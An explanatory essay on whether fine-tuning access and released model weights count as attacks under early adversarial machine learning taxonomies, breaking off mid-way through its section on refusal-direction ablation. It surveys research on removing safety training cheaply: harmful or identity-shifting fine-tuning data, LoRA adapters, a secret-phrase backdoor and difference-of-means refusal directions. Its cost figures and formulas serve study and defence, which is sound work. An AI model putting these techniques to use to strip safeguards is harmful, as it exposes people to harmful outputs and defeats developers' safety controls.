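# Fine-tuning access and possession of model weights: are they attacks in the sense of early machine learning security?

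## How the taxonomies of 2006 to 2011 sorted attacks, and the learner they assumed

Adversarial machine learning is the part of computer security that deals with attempts to make learning systems err or reveal what they have learned. Much of its vocabulary comes from three papers that researchers at and around the University of California, Berkeley, published between 2006 and 2011. They had spam filters and network intrusion detectors in mind. They assumed that a defender trains and runs a classifier, while an outside attacker either slips bad examples into the training data or sends the trained classifier inputs that it will get wrong.

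Outsiders can now alter large language models in two ways. A customer can pay a provider to train its model further on data the customer chooses, and anyone can download some models and change them directly. Either route can remove, often cheaply, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. People disagree about what to call this. Some place it under the old heading for attacks on training, some want a new category, and others see no attack at all, since a person who changes their own copy of a model hasn't broken into anything. Much of the disagreement depends on how the Berkeley researchers worded their definitions and what they assumed about the learner.

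### The language-model terms

A language model's *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. In *pre-training*, a developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuations more likely. The resulting model is fluent and broadly capable, and it will continue almost any text, including harmful text.

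*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small dataset. The arithmetic is much the same as in the earlier training, but the data and the scale differ. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the fine-tuning set as smaller and task-specific, used to fit the model to one job or behaviour. *Safety training* is training after pre-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so later training can disturb it.

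A commercial language model usually goes through the stages described in *If You Don't Understand It, Don't Use It* (2024), a paper on hidden behaviours that attackers plant in such models. Somebody pre-trains the model on a web corpus such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then the company that will serve the model tunes it, and customers use it. Two arrangements let customers take part in the training stage. With a *fine-tuning API*, the provider trains its model on a customer's data without handing over the weights. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as black-box access, because an attacker can only upload data and observe outputs. With an *open-weight model*, anyone may download, run and change the weights, so an attacker has what the survey calls white-box access and can read and overwrite the weights directly.

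### Three axes and an intrusion detector

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presented its taxonomy years before language models of this kind existed. Its running example is an intrusion detection system, a program that watches events on a network and classifies each one as "normal" or "intrusion". A learning algorithm takes labelled examples of both and selects the function *f* that best predicts the labels. Engineers had turned to learning because hand-written rules often missed new kinds of intrusion, but an adversary might now teach the detector to classify events wrongly.

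Barreno and colleagues reserve the word "attack" for actions that target a learning system, and call actions that target a computer system "intrusions". A hacker who breaks into a server protected by a detector has committed an intrusion, while anything the hacker did to the detector beforehand was an attack. They concede that many researchers use "attack" for both.

They then sort attacks along three axes. The *influence* axis matters most in later arguments, and its definitions are short:

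- "Causative attacks alter the training process through influence over the training data."
- Exploratory attacks "do not alter the training process but use other techniques" to discover information, with probing the learner and offline analysis as the examples.

Four years later an enlarged version of the taxonomy appeared in a journal, and in it Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, cut both definitions down:

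- "Causative attacks influence learning with control over training data."
- Exploratory ones "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training."

The 2006 and 2010 versions differ slightly. The 2006 definition of a causative attack includes both an effect (an altered training process) and a means (influence over the data). The commentary that follows it leaves out the means and says only that the adversary has "some measure of control over the training of the learner". Read on its own, that phrase would cover a person who chooses the training settings as well as one who plants bad examples. The 2010 version mentions the data in both the definition and the commentary, which describes the axis as whether the attacker can influence the training data that goes into the classifier. The 2006 commentary therefore gives some support for a broad causative category, though the definitions themselves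 favour the narrow one. Neither version has an obvious place for somebody who edits the finished function by hand.

The *security violation* axis classifies attacks by what goes wrong. In an integrity attack, the detector produces false negatives by labeling intrusions as normal. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes useless, and the administrator may switch it off. *Specificity* is defined as a spectrum from targeted attacks, which focus on one point or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any false negative is enough.

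An attacker who trains the intrusion detector to accept a known exploit commits a causative integrity attack. The attack is targeted if the attacker needs that particular exploit to get through, and indiscriminate if any exploit would do. An attacker who trains the detector to reject ordinary web connections until the staff disable it commits a causative availability attack. An attacker who leaves training alone and looks for an intrusion that the detector already misses commits an exploratory attack.

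In 2010 Barreno and colleagues treated the axes as independent, which gives at least eight classes, and illustrated them with spam. In the causative integrity case, a spammer sends harmless messages that reuse the words of an advertisement planned for later. The advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur can't distinguish the two, so if it retrains on the harmless message, it learns to let the advertisement through. The attack fails if the campaign starts before the retraining, and it works badly with words that the filter already counts as strong signs of spam.

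### The game of 2011

The last of the three papers, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), keeps the axes and adds privacy as another kind of violation, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner. It also presents the contest between attacker and defender as a four-step game.

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*, a procedure that turns a dataset into a hypothesis.
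2. The attacker chooses two procedures for corrupting data, *A*(train) and *A*(eval), perhaps with knowledge of *H*.
3. Learning follows. The training set *D*(train) arrives with whatever contamination *A*(train) has put into it, and *H* turns it into a hypothesis: *f* = *H*(*D*(train)).
4. Evaluation follows. New data *D*(eval) arrives with contamination from *A*(eval), and the score depends on how often the prediction *f*(*x*) matches the true label *y*.

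In the intrusion detector, *H* might be a standard classification method with particular settings. *A*(train) would produce crafted traffic while the detector is collecting examples, and *A*(eval) would disguise the real exploit afterwards. "Evaluation" here means live use, where errors have consequences.

The influence axis determines which moves the attacker can make. In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not use *A*(train) and affects only the evaluation data. In a causative attack, the attacker gains what Huang and colleagues call "indirect influence" on *f*. The influence is indirect because the attacker can reach *f* only through the dataset and then through *H*. Barreno and colleagues, who set out the exploratory and causative games separately in 2010, write that in the exploratory game the attacker chooses the evaluation data while "the defender controls *f*".

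*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a Berkeley dissertation by a co-author of all three papers, adds that each move is either a strategic choice by one of the players or a neutral step that neither controls. Learning looks like a neutral step, because once the defender has picked *H* and the data has been collected, nobody can, under the rules, make *H* run differently, stop it early or replace its output.

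The game relies on the trusted-learner assumption, which is that the defender chooses and runs the training algorithm and holds the resulting model. The defender chooses *H* in step 1 and runs it in step 3. Step 4 implies that the defender still holds the model, because the *f* put to use is the same *f* that *H* produced. The assumption was named after the papers were written, but the rules of their game express it. Those rules include no move in which an attacker picks *H*, or takes *f* and rewrites it.

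Later researchers have stated the premise more plainly. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), an adversary adds bad examples to a dataset and then "the victim runs the training algorithm". The paper calls this "poisoning", now a common term, and cites Barreno and colleagues for the targeted kind. *Mithridates* (2023), a paper on resistance to planted backdoors, assumes that training "takes place in a trusted environment", either on the defender's premises or with a trusted outside service, and excludes attacks on the training infrastructure from its threat model.

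### Two ways to corrupt data

If the attacker can act only through data, an analyst must still limit the amount of data, because "learning against an unlimited adversary is futile", as Nelson puts it. The analyst must also justify that limit for the application. Huang and colleagues offer two models of such a limit.

In the *insertion* model, the attacker has unlimited control of a small part of the training data but cannot change the rest. The natural measure of such an attack is the contamination fraction, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. In the *alteration* model, the attacker may change any or all of the data points, but only to a limited degree, and the measure is the total size of the change.

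Each model came with a case study. The one for the insertion model was an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the words in a message. The attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. When the recipient marks them as spam and the filter retrains, every word in the dictionary gets a slightly higher spam score, and the filter starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder. Rare words have the most effect because the filter has seen each of them only a few times, so a few attack emails change their scores a lot. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in a new message, but a message usually contains several rare words. Nelson found that adding 101 attack messages to an initial training set of 10,000 emails, about 1% of the total, made the filter unusable.

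A spammer can write any email but can send only a limited number. Someone attacking a detector of traffic anomalies on a backbone network can affect many data points but has little control over each one. Each point is a slice of time in which everybody's traffic is mixed together, so the attacker cannot insert their own points and can only add traffic to existing ones. The detector used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the few directions along which normal traffic varies most, and flagged whatever strayed from them. The attacker sent junk traffic along the route they later meant to flood, which increased the variation on that route and tilted the detector's boundary around "normal" towards it.

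Huang and colleagues report that an attacker who could see only the local link raised the chance of evading detection from 3.67% to 28% by increasing average traffic on the links by 10%. A gradual version of the attack added slightly more junk traffic each week over several weeks of retraining, so that each new detector treated much of the previous week's contamination as normal. Weekly increases of 5% or 15% had a marked effect within a few weeks, while slower schedules needed many weeks but were harder to notice.

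In both models, part of the data is beyond the attacker's control, either most of the points or most of what each point contains, and the defender uses that part. The screening method that the researchers built for SpamBayes is an example. The defender trains one classifier on a base set and a second on the same set plus one candidate email, tests both on messages with known labels, and rejects the candidate if it made the results substantially worse. This caught every dictionary email they tried. Screening also slightly changed how the filter handled normal mail. After training on 1,000 unscreened messages, the filter correctly classified 98% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam, compared with 95% and 87% with screening.

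For the traffic detector they replaced principal component analysis with a variant that is less sensitive to outliers, which amounts to the defender returning to step 1 and choosing a better *H*. Many defences in these papers take this form. Barreno and colleagues had already proposed penalising complicated hypotheses, randomising where the boundary between normal and intrusion falls, and checking the trained detector against known intrusions. Whoever runs the training would carry out all of these measures.

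### Why the assumption suited filters and detectors

For the systems of the time, the trusted-learner assumption was close to common sense. An intrusion detector runs on the defender's own equipment. An outsider would have to break into that equipment to change the detector's training algorithm or overwrite what it has learned, and would then have little reason to fool the detector. In the terminology of 2006, such a break-in is an intrusion, which ordinary computer security is meant to prevent. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) states the general principle that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it, so one has to establish a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that everything else relies on.

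Another reason, probably the more important one for what came later, is that an altered private copy was useless to an attacker, although the Berkeley researchers never had to spell this out. Where the harm in these papers is a misclassification, the defender's copy has to make the mistake. The source code of SpamBayes was freely available, so a spammer could have downloaded it and trained it on bad data until it let every advertisement through. The spammer would have gained nothing, because the victims' mail went through the victims' own filters.

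An adversary could still use an unaltered copy for practice. Barreno and colleagues point out that if many sites deploy the same public detector, an adversary with access to it can test an intrusion first and send it only once it passes. This attack counts as exploratory because it doesn't affect training. With a language model, the adversary may want the copy for itself, since its answers are useful to the person who holds it whether or not anyone else relies on them.

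### Whether "unforeseen" is the right word

The Berkeley group did foresee a hostile customer, in a footnote. SpamBayes served individuals and small organisations, and Huang and colleagues found it hard to believe that such people would mislabel messages on purpose to corrupt their own filter. An attacker would have to trick them into it. People are easier to fool into marking a legitimate message as spam than into marking spam as legitimate, so the researchers dropped the integrity attacks that needed the second mistake and studied availability attacks. In the same footnote, they write that the situation "changes dramatically" for web-based mail, where many users may be malicious and may mislabel messages deliberately. They call this a type of "insider threat" and leave it to future work, as they do on the next page with insiders who tamper with benign examples.

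A malicious customer of a fine-tuning API is in a similar position. In both cases, a company trains a model and a person with an ordinary account supplies examples in bad faith. But a web-mail user contributes only a small fraction of the data for a shared filter, and the resulting errors affect other people's email. The fine-tuning customer can supply the whole fine-tuning set, for a version of the model that the same customer then uses.

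The early papers also allowed for attackers who know everything about the model. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on secrets it cannot realistically keep. In the least restrictive form of the 2010 exploratory game, the attacker knows both the training set and *f* completely, so an attacker who reads the weights was within their scheme. The 2006 analysis even covered an attacker who supplies every training point. The papers left out the attacker who chooses *H*, or who holds *f* and changes it. This attacker seems to have been out of scope rather than unforeseen, since the papers had a separate word for break-ins. They may not have foreseen that defenders would one day hand over the model themselves, in a form worth the effort of changing.

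Other papers dropped the premise of a trusted learner within a few years. In *BadNets* (2017), a user pays an outside party to train a neural network, and that party is the attacker, who can make "arbitrary modifications to the training procedure", including its settings. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) refers to "untrusted learners", which is about as close as the literature comes to naming the earlier assumption. Its example is a bank that outsources a loan classifier to a dishonest firm, which can then sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval. In one construction, the firm runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The client cannot efficiently detect this even with the full model and the training data, provided that certain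 standard cryptographic problems are as hard as people believe. The causative definitions of 2006 and 2010 do not cover an attacker who corrupts training without altering the data. Usage had begun to broaden by 2022, when the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* counted as data poisoning both the compromise of training data and "some control over the learning process", for instance when an untrusted third party does the training.

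The papers on outsourced training loosen the trusted-learner assumption by considering a hostile trainer who deceives an honest user. With a fine-tuning API or an open-weight model, the user is the hostile party and the developer who did the original training is honest.

The assumption that the defender chooses the learning procedure is still in use. In *SCR* (2026), a method for spotting poisoned images in a training set, the defender chooses the model architecture and training strategy, and the attacker "has no control over the victim model or training procedure". This is nearly the same as step 1 of the 2011 game. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, has a different threat model. The defender first releases the model's weights, and the attacker then controls the data, the training objective, the optimizer (the rule that converts errors into changes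 of the weights), the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. In the notation of the 2011 game, the defender gives the attacker *f*, and the attacker chooses *H*.

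## Removing safety training by fine-tuning

An attacker can remove a model's refusals without choosing *H*, by supplying the right data to the provider's own fine-tuning procedure. Ten examples can be enough. This is partly because of how fine-tuning works for any purpose.

### What a training step changes

A language model writes an answer one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the request and on the answer so far. Fine-tuning uses pairs of a request *x* and a sample answer *y*, and adjusts the weights to make the sample answers more probable. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write the standard objective as a quantity to minimise, the *loss*. For one example it is

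loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) + …]

where *p* is the probability under the current weights and the sum runs over every token of the sample answer. A token that the model already expects with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9. After each batch of examples, the training software computes the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One such shift is a gradient step.

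Suppose an example pairs a harmful request with an answer that complies.

1. The safety-trained model strongly expects to begin with a refusal such as "I cannot", so it gives the first token of the sample answer a tiny probability. The loss at that position is high.
2. The high loss produces a large gradient, and the step makes the compliant opening more likely. Probabilities at a position add up to 1, so the refusal becomes less likely.
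3. The model uses many of the same weights when it refuses other harmful requests, so those refusals tend to weaken as well.
4. Once an answer has opened with compliance, the model continues it from what it learned in pre-training, which safety training did not erase.

The knowledge in step 4 is present before safety training. The base versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, open-weight models that had not yet had safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4%, respectively, of the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues tried.

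The objective also has no term for requests outside the dataset. If refusals of those requests weaken, the loss doesn't change, so training doesn't correct the change.

### Openly harmful data and disguised data

Three teams reported in October 2023 that fine-tuning could undo safety training. One of them, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), had the same lead author as the 2024 study. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they tested the open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat, the safety-trained version of the small Llama 2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through an API without releasing the weights. They limited attackers to writing the training data and using the fine-tuning algorithm the vendor recommends or enforces, so that the attack would also work through the API.

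To measure harm, they collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and the *harmfulness rate* is the share of responses that got a 5.

The first level of data consisted of openly harmful requests paired with answers that complied. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, five gradient steps on ten examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. The training examples did not overlap with the test instructions, so the models had generalised from a few examples to harmful requests in general. Developers, by contrast, use thousands or millions of data points for safety tuning. OpenAI was already screening customers' training data at the time, but this did not stop the attack.

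A better screen would catch openly harmful data. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade a hundred of their openly harmful examples, it gave every one the top score for harm. For the second level, they therefore wrote ten harmless conversations in which the model takes on a new identity that puts obedience first and carries out innocent requests. Neither GPT-4 nor any of the moderation tools they tried flagged these examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on them produced harmfulness rates from 7.3% to 87.3%, depending on the number of passes through the ten conversations.

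The third level was ordinary data that people use to make models more helpful. The table gives harmfulness rates before and after fine-tuning. The highest rate was for the identity-shifting data.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
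| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Each comparison used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so a change in prompt cannot explain the rise.

The results for the two kinds of attack data don't seem to depend on using GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers repeated the test on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, using a keyword search instead of GPT-4. After fine-tuning on the hundred harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 85.0% on that measure and Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 95.6%.

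An attacker can also hide the change. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of refusals and harmful answers, with a secret phrase attached to the requests that got harmful answers. The resulting model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on the ordinary test instructions and 63.3% when the researchers added the phrase.

### Damage without an attacker

Fine-tuning on benign data is hard to place in a taxonomy of attacks, because the developer may intend no harm. Alpaca is a collection of about 50,000 instructions with helpful answers, and Dolly is a smaller one written by Databricks employees. After a single pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave maximally harmful answers to almost a third of the test instructions. Qi and colleagues describe a developer who turns a safety-trained model into a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and ends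 up with a product that may generate harmful content well outside its educational purpose.

The loss of safety varies a lot. The researchers had removed safety-related examples from both datasets, including 1,902 from Alpaca, to represent a developer who takes no precautions, so the unedited datasets might do less damage. With more aggressive training settings than the official ones, Llama-2-7b-Chat reached 46.4% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, though more passes through the data did not increase the damage. After the standard Alpaca run, the same model scored only 5.2% on AdvBench by the keyword measure. Safety also declined more on some subjects, including malware, fraud and tailored financial advice.

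Whether benign fine-tuning weakens safeguards also depends on the model. In the 2024 study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma to summarise conversations. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's barely changed, from 1.8% to 2.0%. Gemma's rate also stayed below 3% after fine-tuning on database queries and on school mathematics.

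Unnoticed harmful examples in "benign" datasets may explain some of the loss of safety. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found such examples in the training data of LLaVA, an open model that takes images as well as text. Retraining without them restored only part of the lost safety.

Honest data kept the spam filter and the intrusion detector working, and their defences relied on having enough of it. In fine-tuning, honest data alone can weaken a model's safeguards. Their loss therefore does not prove that anyone attacked the model, and a definition of "attack" that covers fine-tuning has to rest on something else, such as the person's intent or whether they had permission.

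Fine-tuning on narrow data sometimes causes *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to write insecure code, for example, starts giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions. This goes beyond losing refusals because the model can give such answers without a harmful request, but it also happens less dependably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly among the largest.

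### Released weights and low-rank adapters

Someone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it without a provider's permission, but they need the hardware to do it. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the training software has to store a gradient and some running averages for each one, which takes several times as much memory as the model itself.

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, avoids most of this. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds on:

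*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. However, *BA* can shift the output of *W* along at most eight directions, which is why the update is called "low-rank". That is often enough to change a model's behaviour when the model already has the underlying ability. The software needs gradients only for *B* and *A*, and it can store the frozen *W* at reduced precision to save more memory.

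Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used this method on Llama 2-Chat models with up to 70 billion weights. With one graphics processor and a budget under $200, they cut the largest model's refusal rate to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests, while maintaining its scores on two tests of general ability. In the same month, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, reported that 100 malicious examples and one hour on one graphics processor were enough to subvert eight models from five organisations. The models still responded properly to ordinary questions, so a casual user might not notice the change.

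Costs kept falling. *Badllama 3* (2024) removed the safety training from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in five minutes for less than $0.50, and from the 70-billion-weight version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, using standard fine-tuning methods. Newer methods cut those times to one minute and 30 minutes. The paper reports that such work took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023. It also points out that someone who has trained an adapter can share it as a file of less than 100 megabytes. Anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can then attach it and remove the safeguards instantly, without doing any training.

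Fine-tuning with a small adapter can remove as much safety training as full fine-tuning, even though it changes far fewer parameters. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on a hundred harmful examples and got a harmfulness rate of 80.6% with LoRA and 80.0% with full fine-tuning. On Alpaca, the rates were 25.2% with LoRA and 16.1% with full fine-tuning. Two other methods that train few parameters did less damage than full fine-tuning on the harmful data but more on Alpaca. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* also found that image-and-text models were less safe after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers removed the harmful samples. They suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a few bad examples.

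### Why so few examples are enough

The leading explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In the 2024 study, Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*. They noticed that safety-trained models usually begin their refusals with the same few words. Given harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

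They then forced the base models, which had no safety training, to begin each answer with a short refusal phrase. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. The models had learned in pre-training that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

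To see whether developers' safety training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base model, token by token, over a set of harmful answers. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)]

where *P* and *Q* are the two models' probabilities for the next token and the sum runs over every possible token *v*. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Further into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model's predictions were much like those of the base model.

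Standard safety training can teach a model to refuse at the first token without changing how it would continue a harmful answer. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the probability of the first token to 0, the whole answer has probability 0, even if the rest would be certain to follow that token. The usual training data doesn't correct how the model would continue, because people who write sample answers don't start to explain a crime and then refuse. Training that rewards or penalises the model's own answers doesn't correct it either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalised.

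If a model's safety depends mostly on the first few tokens of its response, fine-tuning has little to undo. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred harmful examples and tracked the loss and gradient at each token position. Both were far larger at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

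These measurements are correlations, so the researchers also tried protecting the opening tokens. They changed the objective so that the gradient at position *t* is multiplied by a factor

*w*(*t*) = 2σ(β(*t*) · [log *p*(original) − log *p*(current)])

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the two probabilities are those that the original and the current model give to the sample token. At the start they are equal, σ is one half, the factor is 1, and training proceeds as usual. As the sample token becomes more likely than it was originally, the factor shrinks, and it shrinks faster where β(*t*) is large. Once a token has become ten times as likely, the factor is about 0.02 for β = 2 and about 0.89 for β = 0.1. The researchers used stronger constraints on the first five tokens and the weak value of 0.1 after that.

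After fine-tuning on the hundred harmful examples with this objective, 4.6% of Llama's answers were harmful, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. When the constraint was weak at every position, Llama's rate rose to 86.2%. A strong constraint at every position kept the model safe but stopped it from learning. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, it solved 2.1% of the problems, compared with 37.4% when the constraint was strong only at the opening.

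This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, though the result also depended on increasing the step size gradually at the start of training. Without that, the protected Llama still reached 29.1% on the harmful examples and 69.6% on identity-shifting data. The protection also requires whoever runs the training to adopt the new objective, and an attacker with downloaded weights has no reason to.

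The shallow account can't fully explain one result in the same study. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. When an attacker supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model then continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Deeper alignment helped, but after fine-tuning on the hundred harmful examples, the model still gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the test requests. The experiment may understate how much deeper alignment can help, because Meta's own alignment data was not public and the researchers had to add this training to a finished model, a set-up they regard as sub-optimal. The experiment also covers only Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the whole study uses just two model families, at about 7 billion weights each.

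The explanation for why benign fine-tuning weakens safety training is a hypothesis. Safety-trained models tend to begin ordinary answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many task datasets start straight away. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens, and these may disturb refusals, which begin at the same positions. The hypothesis is consistent with how early the damage appeared when Llama was fine-tuned to summarise conversations. Its share of harmful answers reached 22.1% within ten gradient steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

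When the researchers started the summarisation training gently, with no other protection, the share of harmful answers afterwards fell from 23.4% to 3.8%. A gentle start made almost no difference when they trained on the hundred harmful examples (88.9% without it, 89.4% with it). Accidental damage may therefore come largely from a rough first few steps, while openly harmful data keeps weakening refusals throughout training.

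Later work qualifies the claim that a model is safe only at the start of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and examined the model's internal activations there. A simple classifier could use these activations to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer as the answers went on. The model's activations therefore still carry a signal of harm deep into an answer that it goes on writing, and the shallow part seems to be the link from that signal to the output.

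The training method also affects how far into an answer the suppression reaches. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers over the first 128 positions. Averaged over three models, its staged method produced about three times as much total suppression as a standard preference-training method, and the advantage held between positions 20 and 100.

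### Open-weight models since Llama 2

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, and each team chose its own training settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 families under a common procedure. Sixteen had no added defences, and the other five were versions of one Llama 3 model that researchers had tried to harden against tampering. The newest models tested, from the Qwen3 family, were released in 2025.

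For each combination of model and attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored harm with StrongREJECT, which rates each response from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is, so a score of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of responses were harmful. They also discarded any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search can select badly damaged models. When the researchers maximised harm alone, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, and a model in that state may comply with every request but be too incapable to give much help.

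Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90 under their worst attack, and averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 over all malicious attacks. The strongest attack on most models was a form of *jailbreak-tuning*, which fine-tunes a model to comply with prompts designed to get round refusals. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was only slightly weaker. Over all 21 models, jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84, full fine-tuning 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. Benign fine-tuning did harm here too, though much less. The ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

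The developers' post-training made no consistent difference. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under malicious attack, compared with 0.84 for its base version, and Hossain and colleagues saw the same pattern at other sizes of Qwen3. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned versions were more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90 but had started at 0.64, so there were fewer refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

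The exact scores depend on the grader. A second version of StrongREJECT, which uses a small fine-tuned model as the judge, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a score of 0.76 under malicious attack instead of 0.85, though the broad patterns stayed the same.

Larger models resisted fine-tuning no better in a narrower set of tests. With LoRA and 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

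## Removing refusals by editing weights or activations, without training

Someone who holds a model's weights can also remove refusals without training the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in the chat models they studied depends largely on one pattern in the models' internal state, and that subtracting this pattern makes the models comply. Such edits are usually called *abliteration*. They are hard to place in the 2006 taxonomy because they change the model without using training data.

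### The refusal direction

While a language model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. The numbers at any moment are the model's *activations*. They depend on the text, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one request to the next.

A list of numbers also marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

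*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This *difference of means* is an arrow from the typical harmless point to the typical harmful one. Dividing it by its length gives the *refusal direction*, an arrow of length 1 written *r̂*. The name describes what the direction does, and Arditi and colleagues concede that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

*Activation ablation*, which Arditi and colleagues call *directional ablation*, removes one direction from the activations while the model runs. For an activation *x*, the formula is

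*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

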